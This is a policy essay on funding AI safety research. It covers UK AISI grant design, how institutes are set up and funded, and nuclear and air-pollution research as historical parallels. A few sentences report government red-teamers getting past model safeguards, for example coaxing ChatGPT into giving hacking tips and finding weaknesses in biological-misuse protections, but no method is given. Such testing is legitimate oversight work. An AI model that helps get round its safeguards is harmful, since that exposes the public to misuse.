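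Cautious selection would remain a problem even if reviewers' scores were perfectly consistent. If one proposal gets three 4s and another gets two 5s and a 2, their averages are equal, but a cautious panel will pick the first. Carson and co-authors gave active biomedical researchers such choices and found that, unlike funding agencies, they preferred to fund proposals that divided reviewers. The researchers who knew a proposal's subject best had the strongest preference for them. This preference weakened as the budget shrank but didn't disappear. Carson and co-authors estimate that following it would change about 10 per cent of NIH's marginal funding decisions.

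AISI judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether anyone can use the results) and the team's capacity to deliver. A proposal must pass on all five, which is a strict rule for risky work. If reviewers correctly pass a good proposal on each criterion 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, it passes all five only 0.85⁵, or 44 per cent, of the time. A brilliant idea with a doubtful method is likely to fail on feasibility. Funders can check whether they are being too cautious by seeing whether proposals with split scores ever win. As a remedy, the Danish Villum Foundation uses a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer insist on a proposal that the others dislike. I expect this to help most in a field like alignment, where experts disagree about basic matters, but the evidence for it is thin.

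### Contracts, payment and support

Once a team wins a grant, the host organisation signs AISI's standard agreement, which it usually can't negotiate. Work should start within about two weeks, although a team can ask for more time to recruit. The lead researcher must have an employment contract with the host, so most PhD students can take part but not lead. If the lead researcher changes university, the agreement ends.

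Slow payment is a common complaint about grants, and it can lead small organisations to drop out or never apply. AISI's Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 for work on AI security, at first paid only when a project was complete. A non-profit with a £200,000 project would have had to cover the whole sum until the end. About three months after launch, AISI switched to monthly payments in response to applicants' feedback.

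The Alignment Project also pays monthly, but in arrears and only after the team has reported on its milestones. A team with a £450,000 grant for one year spends £37,500 a month. If it waits two months for each payment, it needs £75,000 of its own, which is easy for a university to cover but hard for a new non-profit. AISI will sometimes make one payment in advance, and doing that routinely for small organisations would cost the fund very little.

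Computing is less of a problem because the project offers cloud credits on top of cash, and teams with special security needs can ask for dedicated hardware. Companies can also take part, but they may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in return for a stake in the business. The research sponsor stays involved, typically through monthly calls.

### Research that doesn't fit

Researchers can answer some questions about AI, such as whether people lose skills by relying on a chatbot, only by studying people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. In every discipline they compared, researchers valued such studies more than they practised them. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants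 (1.8).

One interviewee had to abandon a study of how people work with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a major grant. Another thought a computational paper cost less than $1,000, which surely leaves out salaries. These are single estimates, and people who agreed to an interview probably cared about the subject already. But the gap is large enough to matter, because even a systemic grant at the £200,000 limit (about $270,000) wouldn't have covered the first study.

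Delays in ethics approval are a bigger problem for short projects. A two-month wait equals a third to a half of the four to six months AISI recommends for the projects it funds directly. AISI decides case by case whether to release money before approval. A better arrangement might be a small first payment for ethics approval and recruitment, with the rest to follow once both are in place.

The systemic grants did fund some of this research, including work on how automation affects operators' skills and on training union members about AI risks. One project involves the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, the awards were exploratory and AISI planned to invite larger bids afterwards. A funder can detect a gap like this by sorting applications and awards by method. If almost nobody proposes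 a study with participants, the limits on grant size and duration are a likely reason.

### Publishing, and the second round

Each Alignment Project team must submit a final report, which AISI checks against the agreed outcomes. The researchers own what they invent, but the project gets a free licence to use it. Whether they can publish without approval depends on the funder. This is a weakness in a safety programme, and it would be better to let everyone publish by default and hold back only results that would help an attacker.

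It is too early to judge the research, because most of the projects that began in March 2026 are still running. They last 6 to 24 months and will finish between September 2026 and March 2028.

The second round didn't open as planned. In February 2026 the government promised in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that it would open that summer. By August a notice on the project's website said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the UK AI Security Institute still expected to run other academic grant programmes. The notice gave no reason.

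This matters most for the newcomers AISI had tried to attract. It had told rejected applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round, but more than 700 of them now have no date for one. A researcher deciding whether to leave an established field also needs some confidence that more money will be available after the first grant ends, particularly as the effect of a single grant seems to fade within five years. AISI could have spread the same £27 million over three yearly rounds of £9 million, with about 20 awards in each. Some good projects would have started later, but applicants could have planned ahead, and AISI could have corrected its rules between rounds.

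## Setting up and keeping a dedicated institute

AISI could cancel a grant round with a notice on a website, but closing the institute would mean dismissing more than 100 technical staff and ending its testing agreements with the leading AI companies. A government that changed its mind a year later would have to rebuild the institute almost from scratch. The founders of an institute therefore need to think carefully about its mission, parent body, legal status, pay, access to the technology and length of funding, and decide who may change these later.

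Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in early November 2023. Three years later, the British institute has nearly nine times as much money, and the American one has a new name and a different purpose.

### Two beginnings

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the UK government created in April 2023 to judge the risks of the most advanced AI models. Markson, in *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*, describes the taskforce as a government start-up. It had £100 million, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor from outside the civil service. The government renamed the taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November.

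According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the taskforce's research team became the core of the institute. DSIT also asked AI companies to extend their promise of early access to their models from the taskforce to the institute. DSIT kept the taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services. The institute therefore started with staff, money and models to test, and had no duty to promote AI.

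The American institute started with much less. The Department of Commerce put it inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. Congress hadn't provided any money for it, and NIST had only about 20 employees working on emerging technologies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The institute still moved fairly quickly. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and had published tests of a model from each by the end of the year, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). Its researchers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's model with publicly available methods.

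### What the institute is for

DSIT gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This lets staff change what they study as the technology changes, but makes success hard to judge. AISI could make it easier to judge by publishing forecasts. In 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human would need. If its staff had published a forecast in 2024 of when that would happen, anyone could now check how surprised they were.

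Under its founding paper, AISI is not a regulator, does not certify any AI system as safe, and has no say over whether a company releases a model. These limits probably made it easier for companies to cooperate.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. It gained a team working with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child abuse images, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work wouldn't change, which was nearly true. Bias had been one item within one of the four areas AISI planned to test in 2023, and it has kept working on the other areas, including AI systems that escape human control.

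The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and called its earlier mission censorship. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, says this completely transformed the mission "from safety to deregulation". That seems too strong, because CAISI is still supposed to make voluntary agreements with AI companies, write guidelines, and test whether models can help with cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It now also assesses foreign models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged weaker and less secure than American ones.

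CAISI's political purpose has changed more than its technical work. Its job now includes helping American companies compete, which will make it awkward to publish serious flaws in their products.

### Where it sits

AISI has always been a unit of a government department and CAISI is a programme within NIST, so neither is a separate legal body. This arrangement is quick to set up and gives AISI's staff access to secret intelligence that a university or charity would struggle to get. But ministers can move or rename a unit of a department whenever they like.

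In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT. Responsibility for AISI passed to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the independent peer Lionel Tarassenko warned the Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of the most advanced AI models. He asked ministers to ensure that AISI could keep its momentum.

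AISI is now closer to the Prime Minister, which should help it deliver urgent warnings. But the same office houses a taskforce whose job is to use AI for growth and spread it through public services. The nanotechnology programme had a similar conflict between promotion and safety, and its reviewers wanted the two kept apart. AISI may avoid similar problems if it keeps the right to publish findings the taskforce may not like.

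An institute isn't necessarily safer inside a university. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was one of the most influential groups working on the dangers of advanced AI. Wallsten recounts that its parent faculty froze its fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew contracts in 2023, and that the institute closed in April 2024. Donors had been generous, but an interdisciplinary centre with its own money and a high public profile didn't fit how the university managed its departments. Some accounts also blame controversies around its director.

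### Pay, hiring and clearance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) competes for staff with companies that offer some researchers millions of dollars, so it pays an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. Its 2026 job advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, lists five levels of pay from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the technical allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base salary, so the allowance costs the government less than an equal rise in base salary would.

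This has been enough to attract good people. Within a few months of its founding, AISI had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and 23 researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay.

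Security rules further shrink the pool of candidates. The biology job requires the highest regular level of government vetting, for which candidates normally need about ten years of UK residence. Other jobs at AISI have looser requirements. For example, an American in his twenties leads the team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. A new institute would benefit from setting clearance requirements job by job, so that only people who handle secrets need clearance.

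### Access to the models

AISI's tests depend on companies choosing to hand over their models. This worked very well for a while. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

The arrangement then became less secure. In September 2026 AISI said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the next version, Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including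 Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list all the models. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be clear-eyed about how long any deal will last.

In July 2025 a parliamentary question asked whether ministers planned to give AISI legal powers. Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that most AI systems are best regulated at the point of use, by existing regulators. A British law could require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but it couldn't easily force an American company to hand over a model it was keeping in the United States, as was the case with Mythos. The US government has much more leverage because most of the leading companies are American, yet the agreements its own institute signed in 2024 were also voluntary.

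Even when access works, AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their models, so they can measure a dangerous ability without knowing where it came from.

### How long the money lasts, and who can change the mission

In AISI's founding paper, the UK government promised to keep its funding at the 2024–25 level every year until 2030, if AISI could show that it still needed the money. In 2025 the government replaced this with a firmer settlement. Its *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists £240 million for AISI within a four-year research budget from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That averages £60 million a year, close to the annual budget of about £66 million that Mint reports.

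The October 2026 budget added another £120 million to AISI's funding, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). If AISI spends it evenly over the last three years of the settlement, its annual budget will rise to around £100 million. CAISI gets roughly $10 million (£7.5 million) a year.

A four-year settlement is useful because researchers are more likely to leave a secure job for an institute that will still exist in three years. But it protects only the institute's funding, not its remit. Kyle announced AISI's new name and focus in a speech at a security conference in Munich and informed the chair of the House of Commons science committee by letter ten days later (Kyle, 2025). Lutnick likewise needed no vote in Congress to replace the American institute. Three months earlier, Brookings had urged Congress to write that institute into law, fund it properly and staff it with well-paid,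 nonpartisan experts. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had already promised a bill.

A law would have made the change to the institute slower and more public, though a hostile administration can still underfund an agency or appoint someone to weaken it. The agriculture department's grants for biotechnology risk research have continued for more than 30 years under a short section of law. A sensible law for an AI institute might set its purpose, such as testing advanced AI for dangers to the public and publishing the results. It would leave the methods to the staff and require a new vote after, say, seven years.

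### What AISI has produced, and what outsiders think of it

*Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. AISI also published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which measured how fast AI was improving in areas such as hacking and biology. Companies, academics and other governments use Inspect, its free software for testing models. The review also lists a study in the journal *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on what makes AI persuasive. AISI staff, working with OpenAI and Anthropic, found dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse.

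The last result matters most for safety because it gave the companies something specific to fix. According to The Star, AISI's attackers also got a new version of ChatGPT to give hacking tips after about six hours. The company reports back on its repairs after such tests. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the repairs hold, because AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

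Most outside opinions are favourable. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, calls AISI one of Britain's most credible contributions to international work on AI, but its members include AI suppliers and it had asked the government to give AISI more money. Wallsten accepts that AISI shows a government can build serious technical capacity, but says that it, like the American institute, has "already degraded". AISI's larger budget and continuing research on loss of control are evidence against that. Critics in The Star argue more convincingly that an institute with no power to stop a release can have only a limited effect. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI models are safer because AISI exists.

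### Institutes in other countries

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar bodies, according to The Star. Most are much smaller than AISI, and several coordinate existing laboratories instead of employing a large staff.

| Country | Home | Public money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Testing models before release, research, grants |
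| United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | About $10 million a year | Voluntary testing, guidelines, assessing foreign models |
| Canada | Federal industry department, with research run partly through the institute CIFAR | C$50 million over five years | Research, mostly through outside scientists |
| Australia | Federal industry department | A$29.9 million to set it up | Tracking and testing advanced models, advice to government |
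| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host research centre | Research on testing and on safer models |
| Japan | The government's IT promotion agency | Through the host agency | Guidance on testing, coordination between ministries |
| France | A partnership of existing public bodies | Through those bodies | Joint work on testing and security |

The smaller institutes can do more with their budgets by sharing findings and staff. Under an agreement of May 2026, Britain's AISI and its Australian counterpart will exchange findings on new models and may swap staff, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia benefits most from the agreement while AISI has good access to models. If AISI lost that access, its partners would lose some of theirs.

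### What 100 researchers cost

AISI's pay scales make it possible to estimate the fixed cost of an institute with 100 researchers. In this example, 20 are at the lowest of the five levels and 30, 25, 15 and 10 are at the successive levels above, all paid the midpoint of their band. The other figures in the table, except the pension rate, are also assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
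| Researchers' pay | 100 people, £102,500 on average | £10.3 million |
| Pension contributions | 28.97% of base salaries | £1.6 million |
| Employer's national insurance | 15% of pay above £5,000 each | £1.5 million |
| Support staff | 50 people at £80,000, including pensions and tax | £4.0 million |
| Offices, security and travel | £20,000 for each of 150 people | £3.0 million |
| Computing | 8 specialised chips per researcher, running all year at £2 an hour | £14.0 million |
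| Total | | £34.4 million |

The computing cost is the least certain part of the estimate. At £4 an hour the total would be £48 million, and researchers who only test other people's models might need far fewer chips. AISI's actual budget is nearly twice the estimate, but it also pays for grants.

At £344,000 per researcher, CAISI's budget would support about 22 people, and fewer at American salaries. Employing 100 researchers at that rate would cost £34.4 million a year, enough to pay for about 76 average Alignment Project grants annually. A funder can let grants run out, but an institute needs its funding renewed every year.

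Such an institute spends £20.4 million on staff and offices, and a director can't cut this quickly without losing people who took years to recruit. If the government cut the budget by 20 per cent, or £6.9 million, nearly all the savings would have to come from computing, which would fall by half. The institute's 100 researchers would then not have enough machines to do their work.

Matching company pay would be very expensive. Raising the average salary by £100,000 through the allowance would cost £11.5 million including tax, which would add a third to the whole budget. Pay would still be far below a multimillion-dollar offer.

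### An institute for one problem

The UK is also building a separate institute for biological threats, the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, which reproduces the government's plan, says the lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The lab will mostly use AI to build defences, while AISI continues to test whether AI models could help someone make a weapon.

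The government has chosen a different legal form this time. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and it can take money from philanthropists. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a pattern of setting up AI bodies outside existing departments. An independent lab should be freer to set its own pay, and a minister couldn't rename it unilaterally. But it also needs classified information about threats, which the government can withhold at any time.

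Most of the hard decisions come during setup. DSIT's job advert *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab* gives the person who will build the lab 12 months to design its governance and recruit the chair and first executives. They must also secure the classified computing and raise money from industry and charities. The advertised salary is £81,000 to £117,800, less than AISI offers a senior researcher. The deputy director reports to AISI's director and chief technology officer, so the lab will probably work in many of the same ways as AISI.

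£100 million would last just under three years if the lab spent at the same rate as the 100-researcher institute, or nearly five if company credits covered all the computing. The money may run out sooner because biology laboratories are expensive to equip. The lab will need more public money or large donations fairly soon, and will have to use its first years to persuade someone to provide them.

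### How institutes fail

A change of government is the most obvious danger to a dedicated institute. Britain's AISI has survived two, from the Conservatives to Labour in 2024 and from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham in 2026. Both main British parties wanted it, and its work for the security services gave it supporters who don't depend on elections. The American institute fared much worse, because one administration created it and the next distrusted it. Founders can anticipate this problem by asking whether the opposition would fund the institute. If not, it needs a narrower mission or a legal basis.

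Mission drift is harder to see because the institute still looks busy. Wallsten argues that national AI institutes test models because testing is measurable, even where other questions matter more. The count of 30 models in AISI's review, for example, is easy to report but is a poor measure of danger. A rise in the share of staff time spent on tests with a release deadline would be a useful warning sign. If that share climbs from 40 to 80 per cent, long-term research is shrinking even though output is growing.

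Departures to companies do the most damage when the people leaving are those who know how the tests work. An institute should track how long its senior researchers stay and where they go. A researcher who hopes to work for an AI company next year may also hesitate to embarrass it. Past investments can cause the same problem, and Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined the taskforce. The company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion. Ignoring dilution, a £10,000 holding would now be worth over £2 million, so a strict rule on shareholdings can cost a recruit a great deal.

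Because companies give AISI access voluntarily, its staff have a reason to soften a harsh report if they might lose access to the next model, and outsiders would never know. AISI could reduce suspicion of this by publishing a log of which models it asked for, when it got them and whether the company restricted the tests. Parliament could then see if delays were growing before access stopped altogether.

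The opposite failure is an institute that outlives its purpose. Wallsten notes that government bodies that become entrenched acquire their own constituencies and are nearly impossible to reform or close. AISI's founding paper made its funding depend on showing a continued need, but the institute holds most of the evidence about that need. An outside panel should judge whether the need continues, and none of its members should be hoping for grants or contracts from AISI.

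### An institute that nobody can defund

To avoid these failures, Wallsten proposes a freestanding institute to study how to govern AI development, with ten senior scholars, four younger researchers and 20 to 30 visitors a year. His model is RAND in the early Cold War, when its staff helped develop ideas such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He admits that RAND also made serious mistakes, most notably over Vietnam, partly by assuming that people behave rationally.

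Under one proposal, the institute would cost about $12 million a year, which could be covered by drawing 5 per cent annually from a $250 million endowment. AI companies could provide most of the money through a trust they couldn't revoke. Donors would have no board seats or veto, and trustees would serve staggered terms. The institute would be well away from Washington and Brussels so that its scholars spend less time networking.

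The endowed institute's scholars would study companies, governments and incentives, so they wouldn't need access to unreleased models. This would avoid the dependence that troubles AISI, but the institute couldn't answer questions that require access, such as whether a new model can help to make a nerve agent. Endowing the 100-researcher institute on the same terms would take about £690 million.

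Wallsten raises several objections to his own plan. Rules for AI might entrench the biggest companies, or might be unworkable because controlling AI would mean controlling computing in general. Existing models, such as aviation safety bodies, might be good enough, or several overlapping organisations might do better than one. AI's risks might also be too diffuse for an institute to solve. He answers that most of these objections presuppose the analysis the institute would do, and that $12 million a year is small compared with the consequences of needing the ideas and not having them.

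The first half of that answer is fair, but the second half would justify almost any small project connected to a large risk, much as calculations about extinction can justify any safety grant. The case for the institute depends on whether fourteen scholars would produce ideas that governments use. RAND is weak evidence that they would, because it is a single success chosen in hindsight.

Raising the money may be the bigger obstacle. The Santa Fe Institute, which Wallsten uses as his structural model, sought an endowment of $300 million when it began in the 1980s. Forty years later it operates on $9–11 million a year and has recently run deficits. Even a full endowment might run out. If investments earned 4 per cent a year after inflation, $250 million would pay out $12 million a year for about 46 years.

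An irrevocable endowment also protects a bad institute as well as a good one. Wallsten suggests that the founders should revise or abandon the design if the research hasn't informed a single decision after five years. By then the money would belong to the trust, and the trustees would be judging their own institute. The trust's founding document could instead name an outside panel to judge the institute, and a second organisation to receive the remaining money if the panel found that the institute had failed.

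## Taking industry's money and equipment without losing independence

Few safety programmes will get an endowment, which would let them take money from companies once and never depend on those companies again. Most have to keep dealing with the people who promote the technology, who tend to have the money, own the equipment and decide who may examine the product.

A sponsor can protect its product without falsifying anything, by paying for the studies least likely to embarrass it and leaving the others waiting for equipment. Every published result may then be correct, yet the public may still misjudge the danger. The sponsor can also be a government, as it was in the early years of American nuclear power.

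### Safety research under the reactor builders

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both develop nuclear power and license reactors. Safety research belonged to the development side, under Milton Shaw, an engineer whose office was also working on new types of reactor. The licensing staff had no research budget. When utilities applied to build large plants, the staff had to judge the emergency systems without the test results they needed, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the AEC's reactor testing site.

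The most important of those systems was emergency cooling. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency water must refill the core within about a minute, or the metal tubes holding the fuel will burst and the core may melt. Designers had relied almost entirely on simplified computer calculations to show that the water would arrive in time.

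Between November 1970 and March 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. Steam rushing out of the broken pipe carried the emergency water away. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but computer programs had predicted the wrong result, and the Atomic Energy Commission was using such programs to license reactors.

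In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that were stricter than before, but every reactor already running or waiting for a licence could meet them, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter from a 1974 book. That month the AEC also cancelled experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit in the new rules.

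The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group formed at MIT, challenged the rules. Its main questioner was Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties who had never studied physics at college. When Ford and two physicists visited Oak Ridge, they found that the AEC's own experts largely agreed with them. The dispute was delaying licences for one reactor after another, so the AEC opened national hearings in January 1972.

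The chapter is sympathetic to the challengers, but the evidence most damaging to the AEC comes from the hearing transcript and the AEC's own memos. Four weeks before the rules came out, Morris Rosen, head of the branch that assessed reactor systems, and his deputy warned that nobody could predict the emergency systems' performance well enough to base licences on it. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory job that January. Norman Lauben, who had helped to write the rules, testified that a reactor that met them might still melt down if one variable were 20 per cent lower, which was within measurement error. The head of his task force disagreed, then conceded that Lauben understood the question better than he did. The Oak Ridge metallurgist whose experiments the AEC had stopped read out the names of 28 people who shared his doubts.

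Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho for a contractor, testified that his laboratory had to send its reports to Shaw's office before publication, and that his team had cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" when a lawyer suggested it, and said reports should be factual and not speculate. The contractor's president had warned that employees who damaged relations with the AEC might lose their jobs, and Haire later lost his. Oak Ridge's director could protect staff who had fallen out with Shaw only by moving them to work that Shaw's office didn't control.

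Outsiders learned much of this only because they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, which made the AEC release internal memos. Other documents arrived in unmarked envelopes. An AEC lawyer also accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

A reporter for *Science* found that from 1965 to 1968 only $12 million of the money Congress had voted for reactor safety, or 8.5 per cent, went to other purposes or stayed unspent. Shaw's office did more damage by controlling which experiments the rest of the money paid for and what the researchers could say about them.

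The clearest example is the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho. *The Shaw Effect*, another chapter of the site's history, describes the 1964 plan to break a cooling pipe, withhold the emergency water and watch the fuel melt. The team expected to run the test in the winter of 1968. Shaw stopped work when the project was about 10 per cent complete, because he wanted parts built to much higher standards. He had a point, since a test with the wrong parts might prove little. But he also sided with those who thought that good engineering would prevent meltdowns and that studying one in detail wasted money. Construction was on hold from May 1968 to October 1970, so the AEC had no large test to draw on when it wrote its rules.

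### A regulator with its own research office

The hearings ended in July 1973, and the final rules followed in December. The rules lowered the highest permitted temperature of the fuel tubes from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and made companies allow for tubes that swell and burst, the problem the cancelled Oak Ridge work had found. By then Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's new chair, had taken safety research away from Shaw, who left. Funding for the research improved immediately, according to *The Endowment of Uranium*, a later chapter of the Idaho history.

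In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. Development went to a new energy agency and licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which got its own research office. The regulator still had no test reactors, so *42 USC 5845* requires other federal agencies to supply the research it requests and pays for, and to give it physical access to their facilities. The regulator's research budget grew from $52 million in 1975 to $209 million in 1981, according to the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*. LOFT was the most expensive item.

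LOFT ran its first nuclear test in December 1978, ten years late. The engineers had originally planned to let the core melt, but now they would break a pipe and find out whether emergency cooling worked. The reactor produced 50 megawatts of heat, about one-fiftieth as much as a commercial plant, and its fuel rods were half the normal height. In three tests of a large break, the emergency water kept the fuel tubes much cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted, partly because water touched the hot rods again very early. The OECD LOFT Project (1990) acknowledged that this effect seemed likely to matter less in a full-size reactor, so the results were reassuring, but less so than the temperatures alone suggested.

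In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with a small leak, which the operators misread. LOFT's planners had concentrated on large breaks, but after the accident the team switched to small leaks and combinations of failures, and ran 25 such tests.

The reactor cost $50 million a year, almost regardless of how many tests it ran. At its peak, that was about a quarter of the regulator's research budget. In the early 1980s the regulator decided to stop paying, and ten countries, including the United States, agreed to share a further programme of eight tests for $91 million, or about $11 million a test. They argued over what to test. Britain, which was planning a reactor at Sizewell, asked for a large break designed to minimise the early rewetting that had made the American results look better. A sponsor with a different interest therefore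 paid to examine the weakest part of the earlier evidence. The final test, in July 1985, deliberately melted some of the fuel, much as the engineers of 1964 had intended.

LOFT gave regulators measurements for checking the computer programs that had failed in 1970. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began accepting realistic calculations with an allowance for error instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. Some owners used the change to run their reactors at higher power, so the industry benefited from research that its promoters had delayed for years.

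### Sharing a reactor at Halden

A Norwegian research institute ran the Halden reactor from 1959 to 2018 as a joint project of the OECD's nuclear agency. Regulators, laboratories, power companies and fuel makers from about 20 countries paid into a common programme that they renewed every few years, and they could also buy private tests. Researchers put instruments inside fuel rods to record how the fuel aged. In a simulated cooling accident in 2006, heavily used fuel broke into fragments and spilled out of its tube, and regulators have studied that hazard ever since.

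Regulators and fuel makers saw the same results from the common programme, so neither could easily hide a bad one. But joint funding didn't guarantee honest data. The institute later disclosed that staff had manipulated the results of some earlier fuel tests. Sponsors who share a facility still need someone to audit its raw records.

Halden closed largely because of cost. By then, the United States had not run its own loss-of-coolant test for decades. It has since resumed testing after a gap of more than 35 years, in a reactor that dates from the 1950s, according to World Nuclear News' *US restores loss of coolant safety testing capability*.

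### What the regulator could ask industry to pay for

Having its own research office did not protect the American regulator from budget cuts. Its research funding fell from $209 million in 1981 to about $108 million in 1986, not adjusted for inflation. Funding for university research fell from about $9 million to $3 million.

The National Research Council's *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (1986) criticised both the research budget cuts and the way the regulator spent what was left. The United States was about to close all its large facilities for experiments on current reactor types. Seven years after operators misread the leak at Three Mile Island, the research budget included almost nothing for studying human error. The regulator had also merged its research office with the office that wrote standards, and fewer and fewer of the senior research staff had ever done research. The committee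 declined to name a correct budget and thought stable funding alone wouldn't fix the programme.

The Reagan administration wanted industry to do more, and the National Research Council committee partly agreed. The committee thought industry should pay for research when it is the main beneficiary, and that the regulator could order companies to do much of the work it needed, as it had with tests of relief valves. But it wanted the regulator to pay when the regulator's independence was at stake, when it needed an answer faster than companies would provide one, or when the problem was too uncertain for anyone to specify the work. It thought research on emergency planning should be publicly funded, for example, because companies and the regulator disagreed about how much planning was necessary.

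Where companies did the work, the committee wanted the regulator's staff to have access to the facilities and the raw data. It also wanted outside experts to review the results, and the regulator to keep staff who could interpret the data and question the companies' claims. *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, a chapter of the same report, adds that the regulator must not withhold findings because someone might use them to argue for different rules.

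These conditions are sensible, but the regulator was losing the skilled staff that the other conditions depend on. Access to raw data is of little use to an agency that can't analyse it. Companies in joint projects also tended to offer as little as they could for fear of prompting new rules, and some projects stalled in repeated meetings.

### The Health Effects Institute

Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had similarly little reason to trust each other's studies in the late 1970s. A 1977 law had made manufacturers responsible for showing that new emission controls didn't create new hazards. In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Massachusetts, and split the cost of its main research programme. HEI's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor fired on President Nixon's orders. The current chairman, Richard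 Meserve, used to chair the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

HEI's sponsors can suggest priorities, but they don't choose the studies, oversee them or approve the results. A Research Committee writes the calls for proposals, recommends which to fund and follows the work. A separate Review Committee, which had no part in choosing the studies, assesses each final report and writes a commentary that HEI publishes with it. HEI publishes the results whether or not they show harm, and takes no position on what the rules should be. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 11 members of the Research Committee and nine of the Review Committee that year. All worked at universities, and nobody sat on both committees.

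The National Research Council advised that anyone who pays for safety research should help set its agenda. HEI is stricter and lets sponsors comment only on broad topics. That seems a better rule when the sponsor's own product is under study.

A dispute over the Harvard Six Cities study tested the arrangement. Researchers had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and reported in 1993 that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied heavily on this and a larger American Cancer Society study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked HEI to arrange an independent check.

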